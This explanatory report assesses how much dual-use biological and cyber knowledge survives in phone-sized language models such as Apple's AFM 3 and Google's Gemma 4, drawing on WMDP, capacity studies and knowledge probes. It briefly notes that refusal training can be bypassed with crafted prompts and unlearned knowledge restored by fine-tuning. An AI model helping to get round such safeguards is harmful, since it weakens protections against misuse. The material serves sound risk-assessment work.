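# How Much Dual-Use Biological and Cyber Knowledge Survives in Phone-Sized Language Models

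## Phone-sized models, dual-use knowledge and the terms of the question

A phone-sized language model is a text-generating AI system small enough to run on a phone's own chip and memory, without connecting to a data center. Most use between 1 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) at a time. Apple and Google now build them into their phones for dictation, summaries, drafting and similar tasks.

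Once a model ships on a phone, its maker largely loses control of it, since someone with enough skill can copy it off the device and study it. With Google's models, this takes hardly any skill, because Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4, the model family on which Google's newest phone models are based, as a free download under a license that permits modification. This raises the security question of how much knowledge a model of this size holds that could help with a biological or cyber attack.

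A company that runs a model on its own servers has more options. It can screen requests, and it can try to remove dangerous knowledge before anyone reaches the model, which researchers call unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, count this as an advantage of closed models. They add that the main safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests, which users can get around with specially built prompts, and that users can restore removed knowledge with further training. Refusal training therefore gives little protection once someone else has the model, and the risk depends largely on what knowledge its parameters contain.

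### How knowledge gets into a small model

A language model is a long calculation that uses parameters, also called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a guess about what comes next. In next-token training, a program shows the model some text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the parameters come to encode grammar, style and many facts, though the model contains no list of those facts. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages leads to thousands of these adjustments, but a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in the training text, leads to only a handful, and the model may never be able to reproduce it.

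*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's phone model, which has about 3 billion parameters, was trained on about 14 trillion tokens and is stored at 2 bits per weight. The weights therefore take up about 0.75 gigabytes, while the training text, at roughly four characters per token, comes to about 56,000 gigabytes. The model can't retain all the information in that text, but the ratio of about 75,000 to 1 doesn't measure how many facts it loses, because much of the text repeats itself and a model can keep a fact without keeping the wording.

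In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If a training sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting the next word, "Canberra". A teacher might put 90% on "Canberra", 6% on "Sydney" and the rest on scattered alternatives, and in logit distillation the student learns from all of these probabilities. Let S(w) and T(w) be the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token w. Ordinary training minimizes −log S(w\*), where w\* is the token that really came next, while logit distillation minimizes −Σ T(w) log S(w), summed over the whole vocabulary. Another form of distillation takes less compute and uses text generated by the teacher instead of its probabilities. The student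 trains on this text as on any other, so it is exposed only to facts that appear in that text.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. Apple's engineers trained their model to imitate worked examples, some written by people and some synthetic, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Developers usually train models to refuse certain requests at this stage too. Neither a refusal nor a fluent answer settles what the weights contain, because a model may withhold information it has stored or make up an answer.

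Quantization shrinks the resulting model to fit on a phone by storing each weight in fewer bits. A weight normally takes 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Four bits allow 16 values, and two bits allow four. For its 2-bit weights, Apple chose −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scaling factor. Google says the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs 26.7 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 13.4 GB at 8 and 6.7 GB at 4. Such coarse rounding damages a model, so Apple and Google both use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding as training continues so that the weights adjust to it. It is disputed whether rare facts survive quantization as well as general ability does.

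### What phones run in 2026

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. The newest models from Apple and Google fall within that limit only if one counts just the parameters in use. The counts below come from Apple, which introduced its third generation of foundation models (AFM 3) in June 2026, and from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

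| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters in use at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| Google Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Google Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 billion | 4.5 billion |

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, so it uses every parameter to produce each token. AFM 3 Core Advanced, which needs Apple's most capable chips, has 20 billion parameters. The device keeps them all in flash storage, which also holds photos and apps, and loads only a fraction into working memory. Moving weights between the two is too slow to do for each token, so a small block that stays loaded uses the prompt to select a set of "experts" (blocks of weights). The model revises that selection only occasionally as it generates the answer. Apple sets the number of active parameters by task; the new voices and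 dictation use 1 billion.

The "E" in Google's names stands for "effective". Most of the gap between effective and total parameters consists of lookup tables. Each layer of the model has its own small entry for every one of 262,000 tokens, and the phone fetches only the entries it needs. With a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit weights, the Gemma Team put the memory for text at 0.8 GB for E2B and 2.3 GB for E4B. (These figures evidently leave the lookup tables out: the 4.6 GB they give for E2B before quantization is 2.3 billion weights at two bytes each.)

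The term "phone-sized" fairly describes how much computation the phone does, but it is a poor guide to how much Core Advanced stores, because a fact could sit in any of the model's 20 billion parameters. The model may therefore be able to hold many more rare facts than a dense 3-billion-parameter model, although it cannot use a fact in answering a prompt if that fact depends on experts it has not loaded.

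Google's models reach Android users under the name Gemini Nano. On the Android Developers Blog (2026), Google named Gemma 4 as the base for Gemini Nano 4 and said Gemini Nano had reached over 140 million devices to date. The faster version of Nano 4 derives from E2B and the fuller one from E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Nano 4 itself has spread less far. In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) counted seven supported phones in late August, all Pixel 11 models or Samsung foldables. This official list matters less for misuse than for marketing, because the open Gemma files also run on other hardware. In *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, Bonggolto (2026) reported in July that Google had also released a build of E2B for the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones so that app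 makers can run it offline.

Among these models, Apple's 2025 model is the best-documented case of distillation from a larger one. Apple's engineers first trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, then expanded it into a larger model with 64 experts using another 1 trillion. Finally, they repeated the last tenth of the small model's training with the larger one as teacher. Because the teacher was built from the small model and trained on much the same text, its advantage was mainly its greater capacity.

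The teacher for AFM 3 was a far stronger outside model. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters at a briefing that four of the five new models, including both on-device ones, were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). MacRumors calls this distillation, which seems right, though "outputs" could mean finished text or full token probabilities. The evidence for Gemma 4 is thinner, with no comparable statement from a Google executive. The Gemma Team write that they followed a pre-training recipe similar to that of Gemma 3, the previous generation, and do not mention a teacher. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) describes E2B and E4B as "distilled down", which may be meant technically or may just mean "made small". Distillation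 is the more likely reading.

Apple does not rely on its phone model for facts. Its engineers wrote that the 2025 version is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and in the AFM 3 system a separate online service handles questions about current events.

### Common facts, long-tail facts and procedural skill

Dual-use knowledge is technical knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Vaccine researchers need virology, and network defenders need to know how break-ins work. "Knowledge" covers several different things here, and baking is a harmless example for showing how they differ.

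The fact that bread dough needs flour, water, yeast and salt appears in cookbooks and on countless web pages, so even a very small model will contain it. A person could also find it in those sources within a minute, so the model adds almost nothing.

One example of a long-tail fact is the exact ratio of rye to wheat in a loaf that one village bakery sold in the 1950s, printed once in a parish newsletter. A model can't reliably deduce that ratio by reasoning. If it didn't learn the ratio in training, it may well invent a plausible number.

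Procedural skill is the ability to plan, derive, debug and carry out steps. A baker whose loaf has come out dense needs this skill, because the yeast may be old, the kitchen cold or the rising time too short. The baker has to think of a test that tells these apart, change one thing, and bake again. A skilled baker might get quite close to the old loaf by trial and error without ever seeing the newsletter, while a novice who has it may still bake a dense loaf. Much of the disagreement about small models is over whether a would-be attacker is more like the skilled baker or the novice.

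Skill and knowledge seem to shrink at different rates as models get smaller. The Gemma Team compare E2B with Gemma 3 27B, a model from the previous generation with roughly ten times as many parameters. E2B scores higher on competition mathematics (37.5% against 20.8%) and on a coding test (44.0% against 29.1%), but lower on MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic subjects (60.0% against 67.6%). The comparison is imperfect because E2B wrote out its reasoning before answering and the older model did not, which helps most in mathematics and code. MMLU Pro also requires some reasoning. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a small model can learn methods more easily than it can store facts.

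### The WMDP benchmark

The public benchmark for hazardous knowledge in language models is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues count 3,668 multiple-choice questions in the published version (an earlier version had 4,157). *ICCU*, a paper on unlearning by Pan and Wang (2026), lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because more than half the questions concern cybersecurity, an average over the whole set mostly reflects cybersecurity knowledge, and it is better to read the subjects separately.

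Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, and small models can score close to that. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% then corresponds to k = 20%, and a score of 70% to k = 60%. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real models can often rule out an option or two.

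Li and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public test made of truly dangerous facts would itself be a handbook. Their questions cover precursors to that knowledge, closely related knowledge, and individual components of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The work cost over $200,000. The benchmark also tests unlearning methods, so it leans toward offensive knowledge to avoid encouraging developers to remove what defenders need.

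Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to reason through the necessary sequence of steps. Their description of the questions also suggests caution in using the score to measure knowledge of rare facts. They write that the biology questions on building an agent mostly cover material that a low-skilled person can readily find through routine online sources. Such facts are specialized but not especially rare, so a small model could do fairly well on them after losing most of the truly rare ones. Some of the cyber questions require the model to interpret code or binary data, so procedural skill also raises the score.

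These distinctions lead to three views of phone-sized models. The first is that a few billion parameters leave too little room for rare facts, so shrinking a model removes much of the danger by itself. The second is that skill in planning, deriving and debugging matters more to an attacker than stored facts, and that small models keep much of that skill. The third is that gaps in a model's knowledge offer little protection, because a user can fill them later with documents, web search or further training.

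## The view that small models have too little room for rare facts

A model's parameters are numbers of limited precision, so they can store only a limited amount of information, and each fact that can't be worked out from others uses some of that capacity. The largest open models have more than a trillion parameters, which gives them several hundred times the capacity of a phone-sized model with 3 billion. On this view, a model that is made smaller should lose the rarest facts first, including much of the technical detail that an attacker would struggle to find elsewhere.

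### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models can store. They used invented people because the information in real facts is hard to count. A program wrote short biographies, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A random choice among 200 cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Each person's details carry 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name, so ten million people come to roughly 500 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies. They then used the probability each model gave to the correct details to calculate the minimum information its weights must contain.

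The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The number of layers and the type of architecture made little difference. Repetition mattered much more. Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and they stored about 1 bit with 100 exposures. The count covers only the facts, not the wording around them. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could answer questions about these facts after some training on the question format, which models can't do for everything they encode.

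At 2 bits each, 3 billion parameters hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. By coincidence, that is also the size of Apple's 2-bit phone model from 2025. A file can't contain more information than its own length, so that model can hold at most 750 megabytes. Only part of that space can go to facts, because the same weights also have to encode grammar, style and skills.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but for a different quantity. The team trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits, each string carries 704, and there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves. A model gives a high probability to a string it has memorized, so a program can use the model to compress that string into fewer bits. The team counted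 the bits saved as the amount memorized. As they enlarged the training set, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

The 3.6 bits per parameter therefore include everything a model retains about a string, even if no question could elicit it. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, which is closer to what matters for misuse. At 3.6 bits each, 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits would hold 1.35 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation, because the models in the random-string test had at most 20 million parameters.

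*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, apparently on far smaller models, and finds a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter clearly depends on the set-up, and estimates for a model with 3 billion parameters range from 0.3 to 1.35 gigabytes across the three experiments. In all three, storage grows roughly in proportion to model size, and the capacity argument depends only on that relationship.

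Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, and those results support the argument better than the constant does. When a training set outgrows a model's capacity, the model retains less about each passage and relies more on patterns that many passages share. With a large enough training set and no duplicates, their models completed passages from it hardly more often than unseen passages. They also fitted a formula for how well an observer can use a model's predictions to tell whether a passage was in its training data. For models with more than about 100 training tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the observer will do no better than chance on the average passage. Apple's 2025 model had over 4,000 tokens per parameter. A detail that appeared once, in an obscure paper, would probably leave no trace that this kind of test could detect.

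### Testing real models on obscure facts

Models trained on invented people and random strings are very different from the ones phones run. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested released models on real facts instead. (This is Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, not the Li of the WMDP paper or Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year a small town in Maine was founded, and the hardest covers obscure hills, rivers and little-cited computer scientists. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation or by rule.

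Six "landmark" models of increasing size determined the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark, with 32 billion parameters, answers it correctly and the second, with 7.6 billion, does not. None of the six models could answer the questions in the seventh tier. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, with no penalty for wrong answers. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, which left 1,311.

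Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. The line gives a 3-billion-parameter model 32%. The results by tier tell more about rare facts than the average does:

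| Model | Parameters stored | In use at a time | Overall | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 32% | 88% | 31% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 33% | 79% | 26% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 45% | 98% | 62% | 35% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 45% | 98% | 76% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
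| Mistral Small 24B | 24 billion | 24 billion | 49% | 99% | 81% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 83% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% |

The two smallest models answer most second-tier questions correctly but almost none from the fourth tier up, while GPT-5.5, a large OpenAI model, gets nearly everything right through the fifth. The small models' few correct answers on the upper tiers may also be luck. SmolLM2, which has only 360 million parameters, scores 18% on the seventh tier, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, but it is unlikely to have learned that many facts that all six landmark models missed.

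Small models also rarely decline to answer when they lack a fact. Gemma 3 4B answered 90% of the fifth-tier questions incorrectly and declined almost none. Someone relying on it for an obscure detail would usually get an invented one, with no sign of this. Reasoning before answering helps little with missing facts. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, but no gain on the hardest tier.

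### Whether newer small models hold more

A size limit on factual knowledge would give little lasting reassurance if each year's small models stored more facts than the last. Ability per parameter on reasoning tests has doubled every three and a half months, by one published estimate. If factual knowledge followed that trend, probe scores would rise by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed model size. Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

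That gain is not statistically significant, but at the upper end of the interval, factual scores would rise by about 4 points a year, slightly less than the gain from doubling a model's size. Scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, also barely changed (0.03 points a month), although only ten models had published results.

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-ran the analysis from the first version of the paper, dated April 2026, and found two serious faults. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Correcting both faults cut the paper's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters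 to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and later revised the scoring and the questions.

The figures here come from the revised version. The faults most affected the size estimates for closed models, which matter little for phones. Sturb and LawrenceC still found no improvement over time in any variant they tried. Size and score were also still related, though the fit was looser, with R² falling from 0.92 to about 0.82.

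The slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size deserves less weight than it seems to, because it follows largely from how Li built the tiers. The first landmark has 0.5 billion parameters and the fifth about a trillion, and Li set the tiers so that the fifth can answer four more tiers of questions than the first. Four of seven tiers is 57 points, spread over 3.3 tenfold steps in size, or about 17 points per step. But the tier design does not explain why models from 19 developers fall near the same line, or why newer models don't rise above it.

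Individual models stray from the line. The smallest Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, score well below it. Qwen3 0.6B gets 11% against a predicted 21%, and Qwen3.5 0.8B gets 14% against a predicted 23%. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models in the same families score above the line, so Qwen models don't score low in general. SmolLM2 360M, which is smaller than both low scorers, gets 28% against a predicted 17%, though lucky guesses on the upper tiers account for some of that. Judging from Li's error estimates, about nine models in ten fall within 8 points of the line, which leaves plenty of room for training choices to affect scores.

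### Stored parameters and sparse phone models

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced stores 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so its predicted knowledge depends heavily on which number one puts into the formula. Going from 3 to 20 billion is a factor of 6.7, or 0.82 of a tenfold step:

0.159 × log₁₀(20/3) = 0.159 × 0.82 ≈ 0.13

The predicted score rises from 32% to 45%, a gain of 13 points. If only active parameters counted, there would be hardly any gain.

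Among the 41 sparse models in Li's sample, stored parameters predict scores better than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this exaggerates the difference because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range by itself lowers R². In the first version of the data, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with stored ones.

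The individual results are more persuasive. Gemma 4 26B A4B and Qwen3 30B A3B use about as many parameters per token as the two small dense models in the table, yet they score 12 or 13 points higher. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same in a controlled experiment that ruled out the effect of differences in training data. A sparse model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than that of a dense model of the same total size.

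Neither sample included Apple's design. An ordinary sparse model chooses experts separately for each token, so it can use any of its parameters while writing an answer. Core Advanced is mostly limited to the experts it loaded for the prompt, so 13 points is more likely to be too high than too low. In Google's design, the extra parameters are mostly lookup tables. Gemma 3n E4B, an earlier phone model with a similar design, scores 35%, which corresponds to about 5 billion parameters on the line. That is close to its effective size, which suggests that the tables add few facts, although the method is too coarse to confirm this.

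The extra 13 points would also be spread unevenly across the tiers. In the table, models with 24 to 30 billion stored parameters score more than twice as high on the third tier as models with 3 or 4 billion. On the fourth tier they score between 33% and 50%, compared with 7% for the smaller models, and on the fifth tier the scores are about the same. A phone model with 20 billion stored parameters would probably do much better than a 3-billion one on moderately obscure facts but still lack most of the rare ones.

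### Room and allocation

None of this shows that a 3-billion-parameter model runs out of space. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, some 20 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of facts, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At 0.7 bits per word, a specialist literature of 100,000 papers with 5,000 words each would hold 350 million bits of facts. That is about 44 megabytes, or 6% of the 750 megabytes available. Even if specialist papers were ten times as dense with facts as textbooks, the whole literature would still fit.

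Such a literature is mostly missing from small models because it has to compete with everything else in the training text. To study this competition, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on ordinary web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, the biographies would have taken up roughly an eighth of the model's capacity. When they made up 20% of the training text, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb only once their share passed 30%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump.

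Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token well on average, so each bit of storage goes where it reduces the average error most. Let f be how often a fact comes up in the training text. Spending one more bit on that fact lowers the average error by about f. Spending the bit on general patterns in web text also helps, but the benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the error on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), one more bit there is worth αA × M^(−α−1). The fact is worth storing only if

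f > αA × M^(−(α+1))

Below that threshold, the best use of the space is something else, however much of it there is.

To test the formula, the team trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The threshold fell in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with a predicted power of 1.28. If the same exponent holds at phone sizes, going from 3 to 20 billion parameters lowers the threshold about ninefold, and a trillion-parameter model can learn facts about 800 times rarer than a 3-billion-parameter model can. Gu and colleagues also found the pattern in released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. The larger models reliably answered questions about less popular subjects.

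Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar when they trained models on seven parts useless text to one part useful. For facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. For facts that appeared 100 times, it fell by a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per parameter to 0.05. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model could store roughly 19 megabytes of such facts. A fact stated in ten papers gets ten exposures if the model is trained on each paper once.

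The threshold applies to each fact separately, so a model that has learned a famous subject's name may not have learned its lesser details. Li found that models gave the correct name 73% of the time and the correct founding year 47% of the time for well-documented institutions and places. Both figures were below 30% for obscure ones. Texts that mention a bridge repeat its name, but few give the year it opened. A small model that writes fluently about a technical subject may therefore lack the specific numbers that specialists use.

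### From missing facts to safety

Gaps in knowledge could protect more than the average scores suggest, because a difficult task may require several obscure facts. Suppose a task requires five third-tier facts, and a model's chance of knowing each one equals its score on that tier. If the chances are independent, Llama 3.2 3B would know all five about 0.3% of the time, Qwen3 30B A3B 25% of the time, and GPT-5.5 95% of the time. Independence is unrealistic, since facts from one field tend to appear in the same texts. A person could also look up many third-tier facts, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, in a minute. The calculation is most relevant to facts that are hard to find anywhere, and small models do worst on those.

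The protection depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, and developers have considerable control over that. They already add specialist sources to web text, repeat them and have other models rewrite them, so a fact that is rare on the web can become fairly common in training. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million invented biographies. When the team removed nearly half of them, so that the rest appeared more often, a model of the same size reached about 40% accuracy on the full set. A phone model could therefore hold many more specialist facts than its size suggests if its developer wanted it to be good at biology, or far fewer if its developer filtered such texts out.

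None of this research measures dangerous knowledge. Li asked about capitals, museums and computer scientists and made no claim about misuse. Nobody has sorted hazardous facts into the same seven tiers, so it is unclear how many belong in the tiers where small models fail. Some probably belong in other tiers, since much of the information WMDP tests about building a biological agent is easy to find online.

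Li's probes also isolate storage unusually well, because nobody can deduce the year a museum opened. Technical knowledge is less arbitrary, so a model that has learned the underlying principles may be able to work out a value it never stored.

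## The view that reasoning skill matters more than stored facts

People who worry about small models despite the gaps in their knowledge argue that an attacker may need a model mainly for its methods, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result or finding out why something failed. A small model could keep these methods after losing most rare facts. Similarly, a student who has forgotten the quadratic formula can recover it by completing the square, a method that works on any quadratic equation.

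The argument has four steps, some with much better evidence than others:

1. Reasoning is a reusable procedure, so it fits into relatively few parameters. This is a hypothesis with indirect support.
2. Small models can learn to reason from larger ones. Experiments show this directly, though mainly in mathematics and programming.
3. Much misuse depends on planning and troubleshooting. This is mostly expert judgment, and the experts are usually discussing large models.
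4. A small model that lacks rare facts can therefore still be dangerous. This is an inference from the other steps.

### Why reasoning might take up little room

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, with the model storing whatever lowers its average error most. This may explain why skill might survive when facts do not. Knowing the year a bridge opened helps a model predict a few sentences, while the habit of substituting an answer back into an equation helps with a huge number of texts. Training should therefore favor the habit, even in a small model. This inference goes beyond their experiments, which covered only facts.

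Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the compact part of a model that handles reasoning its "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that a core of about a billion parameters could be very good if it looked facts up instead of memorizing them. He argued that today's models are so large because they have to compress an internet full of junk, and that most of that work is memorization. He conceded that a model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't reason properly if it has to look everything up.

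Others doubt that reasoning skill can be cleanly separated from stored facts. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests that a model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so deleting the examples would also remove the technique. He adds that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, which larger models seem to form better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argues that a person who was just as clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb. These are conjectures too, and the best way to judge them is to see how well small models reason.

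### From DeepSeek-R1 to VibeThinker-3B

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with several much smaller models trained on R1's reasoning traces (solutions with the intermediate steps written out). *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered questions using documents. The smallest needed only 3 to 6 GB of memory. The 32-billion-parameter model could already interpret the documents well, but those with 1.5 and 3 billion needed reasoning training in the subject. Small models may therefore not easily transfer reasoning skill from one field to another.

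Reasoning training also works below a billion parameters, at least in mathematics. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that a model with 950 million parameters scored five times as high on a mathematics test as Olmo 1.24B, a somewhat larger open model.

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the approach much further. The team, at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model for programming. They had stronger teacher models solve each problem several times, threw out solutions that failed their checks, and trained the small model to imitate the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, first in mathematics, then in programming, then in science, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. They gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems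 it always or never solves. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes that the architecture is standard, so the model's performance is due to its training.

The table compares the result with those of other models on five tests. AIME26 is a 2026 American mathematics contest, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench v6 and the harder OJBench are programming tests, graded by running the code. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions and depends more on knowledge than the other four.

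| Model | Parameters stored | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 671 billion | not given | 60.8 | 68.7 | 33.6 | 81.0 |
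| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker has less than a two-hundredth as many parameters as the May 2025 version of R1. It beats R1 on every mathematics and programming test for which both have scores, but trails it by 11 points on GPQA-Diamond. It matches the average of the three strongest models in the table on AIME26, but is 4 or 5 points below that average on IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench and 15 points below it on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so small differences mean little.

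A model can also do well on a public test because similar problems were in its training data. Xu and colleagues removed overlapping text and then tested VibeThinker on eight LeetCode programming contests held in the weeks before they published. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, one fewer than Google's Gemini 3 Flash and one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The contests contained only 32 different problems, but the result makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the scores.

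Running such a model on a phone would be slow. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens per solution in reinforcement learning, and a phone generating 20 tokens a second would take about 53 minutes to produce a solution of that length. The delay matters less to someone who copies the model to a faster computer.

### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They call some abilities "parameter-dense" because the same few operations, such as searching, checking constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, solve many problems, so a model can pack them into a compact core. They call other abilities, such as general knowledge, "parameter-expansive". General knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, and learning one does little to help a model learn the next, so covering more of them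 takes more parameters. If this is right, a small model can approach a large one in reasoning while staying well behind it in knowledge.

The GPQA-Diamond gap fits the hypothesis but is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker and scores 6 points higher. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2. Size alone therefore can't explain VibeThinker's lower score. VibeThinker's origin as a programming model may account for some of the difference. GPQA-Diamond also tests reasoning, and Li's probes are much better evidence that storing rare facts requires more parameters.

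The reasoning side of this view also has a problem, because difficult programming seems to benefit from model size too. On OJBench, VibeThinker is 14 points behind the average of the three strongest models. That is nearly as far behind as on GPQA-Diamond, where the gap is 15 points, or about 20 after correcting for guesses. AIME26 is too easy to tell the four models apart, since they all score between 93 and 96.

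A proper test would train models of several sizes in the same way and check whether reasoning levels off at a smaller size than knowledge does. Xu and colleagues built a model with 1.5 billion parameters before their 3-billion-parameter one, but they changed the training as well as the size. They have shown that 3 billion parameters are enough for very strong contest mathematics and programming. How much of reasoning in general compresses this well remains uncertain.

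### Skill that may already be there

Another experiment suggests that some reasoning training adds very little to a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 extra numbers, which strengthen or weaken fixed patterns derived from the weights. They used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%.

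Thirteen numbers at two bytes each take up 208 bits, which is about enough to store the personal details of four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people but too little for a course in arithmetic. One theory in the paper is that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

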